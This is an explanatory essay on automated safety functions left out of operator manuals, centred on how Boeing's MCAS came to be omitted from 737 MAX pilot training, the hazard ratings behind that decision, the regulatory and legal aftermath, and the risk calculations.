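# Undisclosed automated safety interventions and the failures they can hide

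## What it means to leave a safety intervention undisclosed

A safety intervention is an action a system takes on its own to prevent or limit harm. An airliner's yaw damper makes small rudder movements throughout a flight to stop the aircraft from swinging left and right, and the pilots take no notice. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure several times a second when a wheel is about to lock. Error-correcting memory, common in servers, stores a few extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can find and repair a flipped bit before any program reads it. Relays in power grids disconnect overloaded equipment. Some AI services use a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers a request that a filter has flagged.

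Designers sometimes leave an automated safety intervention out of the manual, the training course and the display because they judge it too simple to merit the operator's attention. This goes further than omitting a message each time the intervention acts, which hardly anyone wants. The operator is the person who must act on what the system does, such as a pilot, driver, grid controller, clinician or user of an AI service. Many of these judgements are sound. For example, nobody drives worse for not knowing how a brake controller estimates wheel slip. But people mean at least four different things by "simple", and an intervention can be simple in one sense and dangerous in the others.

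### Four meanings of "simple"

An engineer who calls a function simple may mean that its whole rule fits in a sentence or two, or that it has little authority, meaning that it can't move the system far even if it activates repeatedly. A function can also seem simple because it rarely acts or because the operator can easily override it.

In an invented example, a river ferry's engine controller contains one extra rule. If the cooling-water sensor reads above 95 °C, the controller cuts engine power by five percentage points, then checks again every ten seconds and makes another cut if the reading is still high. On a sound engine, the rule might act once in ten years. Each cut is small, and a reviewer who looked at only one would probably approve it. But twenty cuts, which take just over three minutes, leave the engine with no power. If the sensor sticks at 120 °C, the ferry drifts in midstream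 even though its engine is healthy. The captain can push the power lever forward to restore power, but the cuts resume ten seconds later, and the only switch that stops them permanently is in the engine room, two decks down.

Small changes to the ferry example show that these meanings are separate. Capping the total cut at five points makes the rule's authority small, though it also makes the logic slightly longer. If an elaborate statistical model of the engine then replaces the fixed threshold, nobody aboard could follow the logic, but the rule can still do very little harm because of the cap. If the rule acts on every crossing, the captain learns how it behaves within a week, whether or not the manual describes it. Moving the switch next to the lever makes the override easy, at least for a captain who knows what the switch is for.

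Aviation's official definition of a complex system does not depend on the length of the system's program. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, counts a system as complex when its operation, failure modes or failure effects are hard to comprehend without analytical methods. Any one of these is enough, so the ferry rule could qualify. Its operation is easy to understand, but it takes some work to see what the rule does with a bad sensor in a strong current. The circular's predecessor, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), told engineers to disregard the complexity of software when deciding whether a system was complex, because separate procedures controlled software, so a short program did not make a system simple under that edition either.

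### What designers can withhold, and from whom

Disclosure means telling people in advance that an intervention exists and how it behaves, through manuals, training or documentation. Indication means signaling to them during operation that an intervention is acting or has failed. A designer can provide plenty of one and little of the other.

A designer may withhold the existence of an intervention, the logic it follows, its current state, or the fact that it has failed. Drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes typically learn everything except the logic. The handbook mentions the system, the pedal shudders while it works, and a dashboard lamp lights when it has failed. Most users of error-correcting memory do not know it exists, but the server's administrator can often read a log of the repairs.

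Whether an intervention is disclosed depends as much on who is told as on what they are told. It may be unknown to the operator, to the operator's employer (an airline, a hospital), to the regulator, or to an independent tester, and they need the information for different purposes. The employer has to decide what training to give. The regulator has to judge whether the manufacturer has found all the ways the intervention can go wrong, so it needs to know more than that the intervention exists. A tester who does not know about a fallback may credit one AI model with answers that came from another. A manufacturer can inform one audience and not another, for example by describing a function in full in its certification papers but leaving it out of the pilots' manual.

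Well-known classifications of automation deal mostly with indication. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) reproduces and criticises a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. In its top four levels, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much the person is told. At level 7 the computer reports every action afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 it reports only when its own criteria call for it, and at level 10 it leaves the human out entirely. None of these levels specifies whether anyone told the person beforehand that the function existed, so a level 7 machine can still confuse its operator if the report names something the operator has never heard of.

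The FAA had to make the same distinction when it revised its general safety rule for the systems of large aircraft. The draft required the manufacturer to give the crew information about unsafe operating conditions. Canada's regulator objected that a manufacturer could read this as a call for documents or training, when the purpose was to have alerts in the cockpit. The FAA agreed, and the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires the aircraft and its systems to supply the information. This requirement covers any condition that would contribute significantly to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome if the crew failed to detect it and deal with it. According to the FAA's circular, the aircraft's own behaviour, such as buffeting, can sometimes serve as the signal. Under the circular, losing a warning is itself a malfunction, and is considered fairly serious unless the manufacturer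 shows otherwise.

Other provisions govern disclosure. Manufacturers must describe in the flight manual what the crew should do after a failure, but the FAA's 1988 guidance made an exception for procedures "accepted as normal airmanship". A designer who believed that any competent pilot would handle a malfunction by ordinary flying had no reason under that guidance to include the response in the manual.

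Systems theory helps explain why an operator needs both indication and disclosure. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out conditions for control drawn from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. Indication helps the operator observe the system's state, while disclosure informs the operator's model, which consists of beliefs about the system's states and how it will respond to each action. A warning light is of limited use if that model doesn't include what the light refers to.

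### Hazard assessment and the severity classes

In aircraft certification, much of what pilots eventually learn about a function depends on an early judgement of how severe its malfunctions would be. Engineers make this judgement in a hazard assessment (formally, a functional hazard assessment). For each function, they consider how the aircraft, the crew and everyone else would be affected if it stopped working or acted when it should not. They then give each malfunction a severity class, which has a maximum permitted probability. The assessment relies largely on experienced judgement, and the FAA wants it done early and updated as the design changes.

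| Severity class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour, 2024 | Treatment in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload | About 10⁻³, for reference only | Minor: may be more frequent than 10⁻⁵ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Major: between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew too loaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ | Part of "major", under the name "severe major" |
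| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic: about 10⁻⁹ |

A malfunction with no effect on safety has no limit. The figure for minor malfunctions is only a reference value, and manufacturers need not prove that they meet it.

These rates are averages. Engineers estimate how many times the malfunction will happen over the life of every aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A major malfunction at its limit would then be expected about 600 times across the fleet, a hazardous one six times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times, or roughly a 6 percent chance of ever happening.

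In 1988, the single class "major" covered everything from 600 expected events in that imaginary fleet to less than one. The FAA said that the worse cases within the class should be rarer, and told manufacturers to agree on a figure with the certifying office early. In its 2022 proposal for the new rule, the FAA said that the class was too broad and that splitting off "hazardous" better described effects on the crew. It had already been accepting the finer scale from manufacturers for more than a decade, so a reader who finds "major" in an older certification document has to check which scale the document uses.

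Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives a small number, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. In the FAA's example, a hidden fault with a probability of one in 1,000 and a second failure at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour have a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. The multiplication is wrong if the failures share a common cause, a single event or fault that triggers several effects assumed to be independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. It also warns that malfunctions that are minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

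*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) found that the severity class assigned to a malfunction drives the requirements for equipment design, crew procedures and training. Engineers may choose a milder class because they expect the crew to notice the malfunction and correct it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the signs of trouble seem recognisable and the workload tolerable, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. But whether a crew recognises a malfunction depends partly on what they have learned about the function, and the severity class helps determine what they learn. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore lead to training that leaves them less able to recognise the malfunction.

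The best-known rating of this kind was for MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, a Boeing 737 MAX function that trimmed the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which a vane on each side of the fuselage measures. The NTSB found that Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation "major" on the assumption that pilots would respond in time. The FAA's 2024 circular tells manufacturers to also consider what happens if the crew does nothing or reacts late and, if the consequences are severe, to reassess what the crew is shown. This makes the rating somewhat less dependent on the assumption that pilots will respond in time, provided the engineers are realistic about how late a crew might react.

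### Why designers stay silent, and why operators object

Operators can take in only so much information. Training hours are limited, so a lesson on a function that may act once in a career displaces a lesson on something else, perhaps an engine fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) says reform should aim to give pilots accurate mental models of their automation without burdening them with intricate systems knowledge "beyond what is necessary". Sometimes the operator could do nothing with the information anyway. Shneiderman groups anti-lock brakes with airbags and pacemakers as devices that must act too fast for human control, and he proposes extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use as the remedy. Warnings can also do harm. The FAA cautioned in 1988 that false warnings can be more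 hazardous than no warning, and alarm overload is a familiar problem in hospitals. Current FAA guidance lets designers suppress an alert during a critical phase such as takeoff, when knowing about a problem may be more dangerous than not knowing.

But operators cannot diagnose an intervention they do not know exists. According to Dobbe, Leveson holds that accidents often occur when the controller's model of a process does not match the process itself, leading the controller to take a wrong action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong moment, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. The ferry captain could make all of these mistakes while behaving sensibly. Power is falling, so the captain suspects the fuel and sends the engineer to check the filters. Pushing the lever forward seems to help, which appears to confirm that the fault is intermittent. Nobody checks the temperature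 sensor because nobody aboard knows that it can affect the engine. One line in the manual, saying that a high temperature reading reduces power and where to find the switch, would have sent the engineer to the right place, even without the threshold, the ten-second interval or the code.

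## How MCAS came to be left out of the pilots' manual

Boeing's draft operations manual for 737 MAX pilots once referred to MCAS. On 30 March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the references, and an FAA official agreed. MCAS later played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The most detailed account of the decision to omit MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting some two dozen interviews. They quote Boeing's internal emails at length, but they are also arguing a case against the company, and the emails don't always support their inferences.

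### A handling problem and a software remedy

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low because it was designed in 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. In this position, the engines and their casings tended to pitch the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift, or stalls.

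The problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a certification test that pilots fly at high speed and a high angle of attack. The force needed to pull the control column back has to change smoothly during the turn, but on the MAX the pilots felt the resistance slacken. Boeing added MCAS after trying small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabilizer's angle, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The 737 already had a speed trim system that moved the stabilizer without a pilot's command, and Boeing built MCAS as an extension of that system.

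### What the software did

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It used only one of the two angle-of-attack vanes on each flight, alternating between left and right. If the reading from that vane exceeded a threshold that varied with airspeed, MCAS trimmed the nose down. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its previous position.

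The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel. But according to the NTSB, MCAS gave another nose-down command five seconds after the pilot used the switches if the reading was still high. This made sense when the vane was working, because a reading that stayed high meant the aircraft was still close to a stall. If the vane was stuck at a high reading, though, the cycle could continue for as long as the pilot kept correcting it.

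In the original design, MCAS activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high, as in a tight turn, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further to do the same job.

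MCAS on the 737 MAX had fewer safeguards than the version Boeing had already put on the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker derived from the 767. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's version took data from at least two angle-of-attack vanes, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. A pilot could also deactivate it by pulling back on the column.

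### Why Boeing ranked a malfunction as "major"

In the hazard assessment for normal flight, Boeing's engineers identified two ways MCAS could act when it should not. In one of them, the stabilizer moved all the way to the MCAS limit. The engineers ranked both "major", so Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

The engineers ranked the same kind of malfunction "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn, where the stricter limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour applied. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports that they multiplied the probability of the fault by 10⁻³, their assumed probability that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight range. A fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour would then have met the limit. That is looser than the 10⁻⁵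 already required for a "major" malfunction, so the "hazardous" ranking placed no extra demand on the reliability of MCAS. The panel said that multiplying the probabilities in this way was not a standard industry approach.

The "major" ranking assumed that pilots would respond in time, and Boeing told the NTSB why it expected them to. It said a crew would readily notice unwanted trim because the cockpit trim wheel would turn, the flight path would change or the column would feel heavier. The crew could then return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. If the nose-down trim continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction for which they already had a procedure. Boeing applied similar assumptions to flight controls on all its models, including that a pilot would re-trim at once and would not need exceptional skill or strength. These assumptions were consistent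 with FAA rules and guidance.

Boeing also assumed that the pilot would respond within about four seconds. This figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allowed a test pilot one second to recognise a deliberately induced fault and three more to start correcting it. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four seconds. It traced the three-second reaction time to an era when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

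The assumption that pilots would react in four seconds mattered more under the larger limit. At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 0.6 degrees takes just over two seconds, so under the old limit the first movement would have ended before the pilot reacted. A movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, so after March 2016 the size of the first movement depended on how quickly the pilot reacted.

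To check the ranking, Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabilizer moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty vane. On the real aircraft, a falsely high reading from the vane could also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. This is a reasonable way to test whether pilots notice a moving stabilizer, but it does not show whether they would pick it out from several other alarms. After the March 2016 change, pilots evaluated the malfunction again in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the "major"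 ranking.

The ranking had earlier depended openly on what pilots would know. In November 2012, after a test pilot reacted too slowly in a simulator session, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about a stabilizer runaway in a wind-up turn. The engineer asked whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of MCAS would respond quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" ranking, or whether Boeing should raise it to "catastrophic" because some would not. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS would lack the knowledge on which the case for "hazardous" depended.

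### The training target and the "new function" minutes

While the engineers were assessing hazards, Boeing was also pursuing a commercial target. It wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator sessions. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots moving between related aircraft. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin, Level B can use lectures or computer lessons and includes a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft.

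In an email of 4 May 2013, Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, listed 14 open issues. One was keeping the training to 16 hours or less at Level B. Teal mentioned an autopilot change, made necessary by the addition of MCAS, as one of the threats to that target. Teal later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B training had been "a design objective".

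Later that month, a group of employees discussed what to call MCAS. An entry in Boeing's compliance-tracking database described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because of the changes to manuals and training. It recommended looking into dropping the name and covering the function under "revised speed trim". According to a 7 June email summarising the outcome, there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was "a new function", so the group would keep using the name inside the company and describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They checked the plan with an authorized representative (a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf), who agreed.

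Boeing disputes the committee's interpretation of this. In a September 2020 letter, the company pointed out that the group had decided to keep the name, and that over many years Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the existence of MCAS from the FAA and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. It objected to the employees' reason for stressing this. They had chosen the description to limit costs and scrutiny, and nothing in the minutes suggests they thought it would help anyone understand the aircraft.

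The description was also a poor guide to how the function behaved. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than speed trim did, and Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash warned that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. A pilot who made that mistake would have less reason to intervene, since speed trim moves the stabilizer in normal flight.

### The indicator light

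Boeing considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, which would have told pilots about the system without any change of policy on manuals. A design memo of November 2012 included a mock-up of the light. According to an email about a meeting in May 2014, an MCAS failure would be "minor" if a light alerted the crew to it and "major" if not. But the email also raised the possibility of doing without an indication, "after all, what would the crew do?" Another option was to use the existing light for a speed trim failure, although the email noted that speed trim was "not all that reliable".

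John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in 2019 that the company had deleted the separate light for MCAS because the existing speed trim light now covered its function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered this a missed chance to let pilots know that MCAS existed. It probably was, since a labelled light would have needed an explanation in the manual. But the light was meant to show that MCAS was unable to act. On the accident flights MCAS acted when it should not have, so the light might well have stayed dark.

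### 30 March 2016

At eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved extending MCAS to low speeds. Teal later told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he approved the design, he had not known that MCAS relied on a single vane or could activate repeatedly. At 11:16 the same morning, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed the part of the FAA that evaluates pilot training and asked to remove MCAS from the operations manual and training material. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official who granted the request did not know about the change approved that morning, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

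Boeing's description fit the original version, which activated only in a hard, high-speed turn. Even the extended version would rarely have activated in airline service as long as the vane was working. But with a faulty vane, it could activate during an ordinary climb as soon as the crew retracted the flaps. Boeing had described how often pilots would encounter MCAS when everything worked, which was a poor guide to whether they would need to know about it when something broke.

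In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the training tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX. Asked in 2019 why MCAS was not in the manual, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without adding "more information than what is useful for the pilots".

In the emails quoted by the committee, nobody cites the "major" ranking as a reason for the removal. But the ranking assumed that pilots would handle a malfunction with a procedure they already knew. If so, there was no new procedure to teach, and a description of MCAS would look like surplus detail. The training target gave Boeing a financial reason to accept that conclusion, and the 2013 minutes show that some employees had this cost in mind when they chose how to describe the function. The committee concluded that concerns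 about cost, training and certification "appear to have driven" the effort to play MCAS down. That reading of the minutes seems right to me, but Forkner or Muilenburg may still have sincerely thought the information useless to pilots.

Engineers had one more chance to reconsider MCAS after 13 June 2016, when a test pilot flying slowly found that it kept undoing the pilot's own trim. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that the problem was not a safety matter, except that a pilot who kept working against MCAS might gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. At a review on 22 June, participants discussed a falsely high reading and noted that it would also affect other systems, such as the stick shaker. They took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS,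 concluding that "MCAS is small in comparison" and needed no redesign. The NTSB later cited the same combination of alerts as a reason crews might fail to recognise what was happening.

### What the FAA could see

The FAA had some information about MCAS. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed regulators many times of the extension to low speed, and that FAA staff had watched the extended version during flight tests. The official who approved the manual change had not heard about the extension, and worked in a different part of the agency from the engineers who certified the flight controls.

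The written record would not have helped much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the older 737. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the extension of MCAS to low speed. FAA engineers received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

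The panel also found that Boeing had done several of its risk and failure analyses one change or subsystem at a time, without an integrated analysis of the whole aircraft. This approach could miss hazards. For example, the vanes were the same as on the 737 NG, so the rules for modified aircraft did not count them as a change, even though one of them could now move the stabilizer. Nobody flagged MCAS for extra human-factors scrutiny, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it.

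The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and a manufacturer work out how to deal with an unusual feature. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the column felt, which the regulations had never anticipated. The panel thought that writing an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that the pilot moves with the column. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel was judging with hindsight, but it included FAA staff, who had no obvious reason to be hard on their own agency.

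### Boeing's case for leaving it out

Boeing argued that a pilot does not need to know why the stabilizer is moving in order to stop it. The runaway stabilizer procedure told the crew to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, flip two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and trim by hand with the wheel. These steps work whether the cause is MCAS or a short circuit. Teaching each possible cause separately would take time and might lead a crew to look for the cause when they should be using the switches. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash did stop the movements with the cutout switches, which gives the argument some support.

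Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous unwanted trim as a runaway. The weakness in this reasoning is that the trim from MCAS could be intermittent. MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, waited five seconds and started again. A crew who did not know about this cycle could think the trim switches had solved the problem.

The order of the steps mattered too. The trim wheel gets harder to turn by hand as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore wanted the procedure to put more emphasis on using the electric trim to rebalance the aircraft, and warned about crews using the cutout switches first. A crew could follow the right procedure and still be left with a stabilizer that was very hard to move. A description of the MCAS cycle would have given crews a reason to trim fully before cutting off the motor, but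 a single sentence about MCAS would not have fixed the problem.

In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its rationale for removing MCAS from the pilots' manual was still valid and that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. In October 2019 Hamilton told Congress that "pilots do want more information" and that Boeing would add it to the manuals.

### Engineering judgement, alleged concealment and the criminal case

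Several of the decisions that look worst in hindsight were engineering judgements that the rules allowed Boeing to make, including the "major" ranking, the four-second assumption and the choice not to simulate a faulty vane. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no violations of its requirements. Boeing apparently never reported the unfavourable 2012 simulator result, but no specific rule required it to.

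In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged as part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a case while a company meets certain conditions. A few months earlier, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had written that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had been deliberately deceptive or had shown poor judgement. A federal jury in Texas acquitted Forkner of fraud charges in 2022.

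The case against the company has ended without a trial or a conviction. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court on a challenge by the victims' families, sets out the history. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the trial court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later the department decided to drop the charge in return for a new agreement, dated 29 May 2025 (Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures (Fortune, 2025), and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

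Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions, holding that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights as victims and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now considered it too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The dismissal stands, although prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

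Civil claims have done more to settle who was responsible for the deaths. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported in August that Boeing had admitted 100 percent responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in a public courtroom, in a case brought by a passenger's widow. Accepting responsibility for a crash does not mean admitting that anyone meant to deceive a regulator, and no court has tried that question against Boeing itself.

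## Why a rarely active function can decide the outcome

MCAS did nothing on almost every flight, so it was easy to think of it as a small part of the aircraft's total risk. But for a malfunction that will destroy the aircraft unless the pilots deal with it, the risk depends on only two numbers:

loss rate = malfunction rate × probability that the operator fails to recover

The probability of failing to recover applies only to flights on which the malfunction has already happened. It does not depend on how often the function works correctly, so a long record of inactivity provides little evidence about the loss rate.

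### What a "major" ranking implies about pilots

The limit for a "major" malfunction is about one in 100,000 flight hours, and the limit for a catastrophe is about one in a billion. If a mishandled malfunction destroys the aircraft, a function at the "major" limit meets the catastrophic limit only if crews fail at most once in 10,000 malfunctions:

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴

FAA guidance allows engineers to assume that crews will respond correctly to a malfunction, which in effect sets the probability of a mishandled response at zero. The true probability has to be very close to zero to keep the loss rate within its limit. If crews mishandled one malfunction in 1,000, which is good by most standards, the loss rate would still be ten times too high.

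The margin grows if the malfunction is rarer than the limit requires, but not by enough to make up for crews handling it badly. Suppose a function malfunctions once in a million flight hours, ten times less often than "major" allows, and half of all crews fail to recover. Five aircraft would then be lost per 10 million flight hours.

For comparison, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million jet and turboprop flights combined in 2021–2025. Commercial jets flew 56.5 million hours over 25.6 million departures in 2014 (Flight Safety Foundation), an average of about 2.2 hours per flight. At that length, the IATA rate is about 0.8 fatal accidents per 10 million hours, from all causes.

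| Crews who fail to recover | Losses per 10 million hours, at one malfunction per million hours | Compared with fatal accidents from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | About six times as many |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | Slightly more |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | About an eighth |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 (the catastrophic limit) | About an eightieth |

The conversion is rough, since average flight lengths vary and IATA's count includes accidents that most people aboard survived, but neither would close a sixfold gap. Yet this function would malfunction on only one flight in roughly 450,000, and a pilot with a 20,000-hour career would have a 2 percent chance of ever encountering a malfunction.

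### Two crashes in three malfunctions

Investigators know of three flights on which MCAS malfunctioned: the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft's previous flight, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Both crashes killed everyone aboard.

Three flights are too few to establish that the probability of failure is two-thirds. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 99 percent. But they do cast serious doubt on a very low probability. If crews failed once in 100 malfunctions, the chance of two or more failures in three would be about one in 3,400. If they failed once in 10,000, it would be about one in 33 million.

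These calculations treat the flights as independent and representative, but they were neither, and two involved the same aircraft and the same faulty vane. Selection is also a problem, because crashes attract investigators and a crew that recovered might have left no public record. But for the true figure to be one in 100, there would have to be another 197 malfunction flights that nobody has identified. That is hard to believe because the fleet had only 387 aircraft when regulators grounded it, especially since the faulty vane made the captain's control column shake from takeoff.

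The malfunction rate looks much less alarming. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates, based on unofficial data, of roughly two catastrophic accidents per million MAX flights. That implies about a million flights in all, or some 2.2 million hours at the average length above. Three malfunctions in that time is a little over one per million hours, which is well within the "major" limit of ten and would still be within it if the fleet had flown half as much. MCAS malfunctioned about as rarely as its ranking required, but crews failed to recover far more often than the ranking allowed.

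### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

The FAA did the same kind of calculation after the Lion Air crash, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the method multiplies the number of times a fault will occur over the fleet's remaining life by the probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome and by the severity of that outcome. When a crash kills everyone aboard, the severity is about one, so the method reduces to the loss-rate formula multiplied by the hours the fleet will fly.

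The FAA completed the analysis on 3 December 2018 (FlightGlobal, 2019). It assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years and found that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the same figures and adds that anything above 0.02 obliges the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety order to airlines. The agency had already issued one on 7 November, telling airlines to make pilots aware of the procedure for unwanted trim caused by a bad vane, but it did not mention MCAS.

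The FAA's estimate accounted for the directive by assuming that 99 of 100 crews would respond successfully. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that this meant responding within 10 seconds. The House Transportation Committee called the assumption a gross overestimate, because a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in the 2012 simulator session. One pilot's response can't establish a success rate, but the FAA still needed evidence for the rate it assumed.

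If pilots fail to handle one malfunction in 100, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 60,000 hours, that is about five malfunctions per million hours, again within the "major" limit. But aircraft would be lost at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about fifty times the catastrophic limit, even on the FAA's generous assumption about pilots.

The assumption mattered most for deciding how long the fleet could keep flying. Steve Dickson, the FAA's administrator, said in 2019 that the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix, which it expected by July 2019. If about 350 aircraft each flew at a rate of 2,000 hours a year during the seven months between the analysis and the fix, one crew failure per 100 malfunctions would mean about a 2 percent chance of another crash. If half the crews failed, about one crash would be expected.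 The Ethiopian aircraft crashed a little over three months after the analysis.

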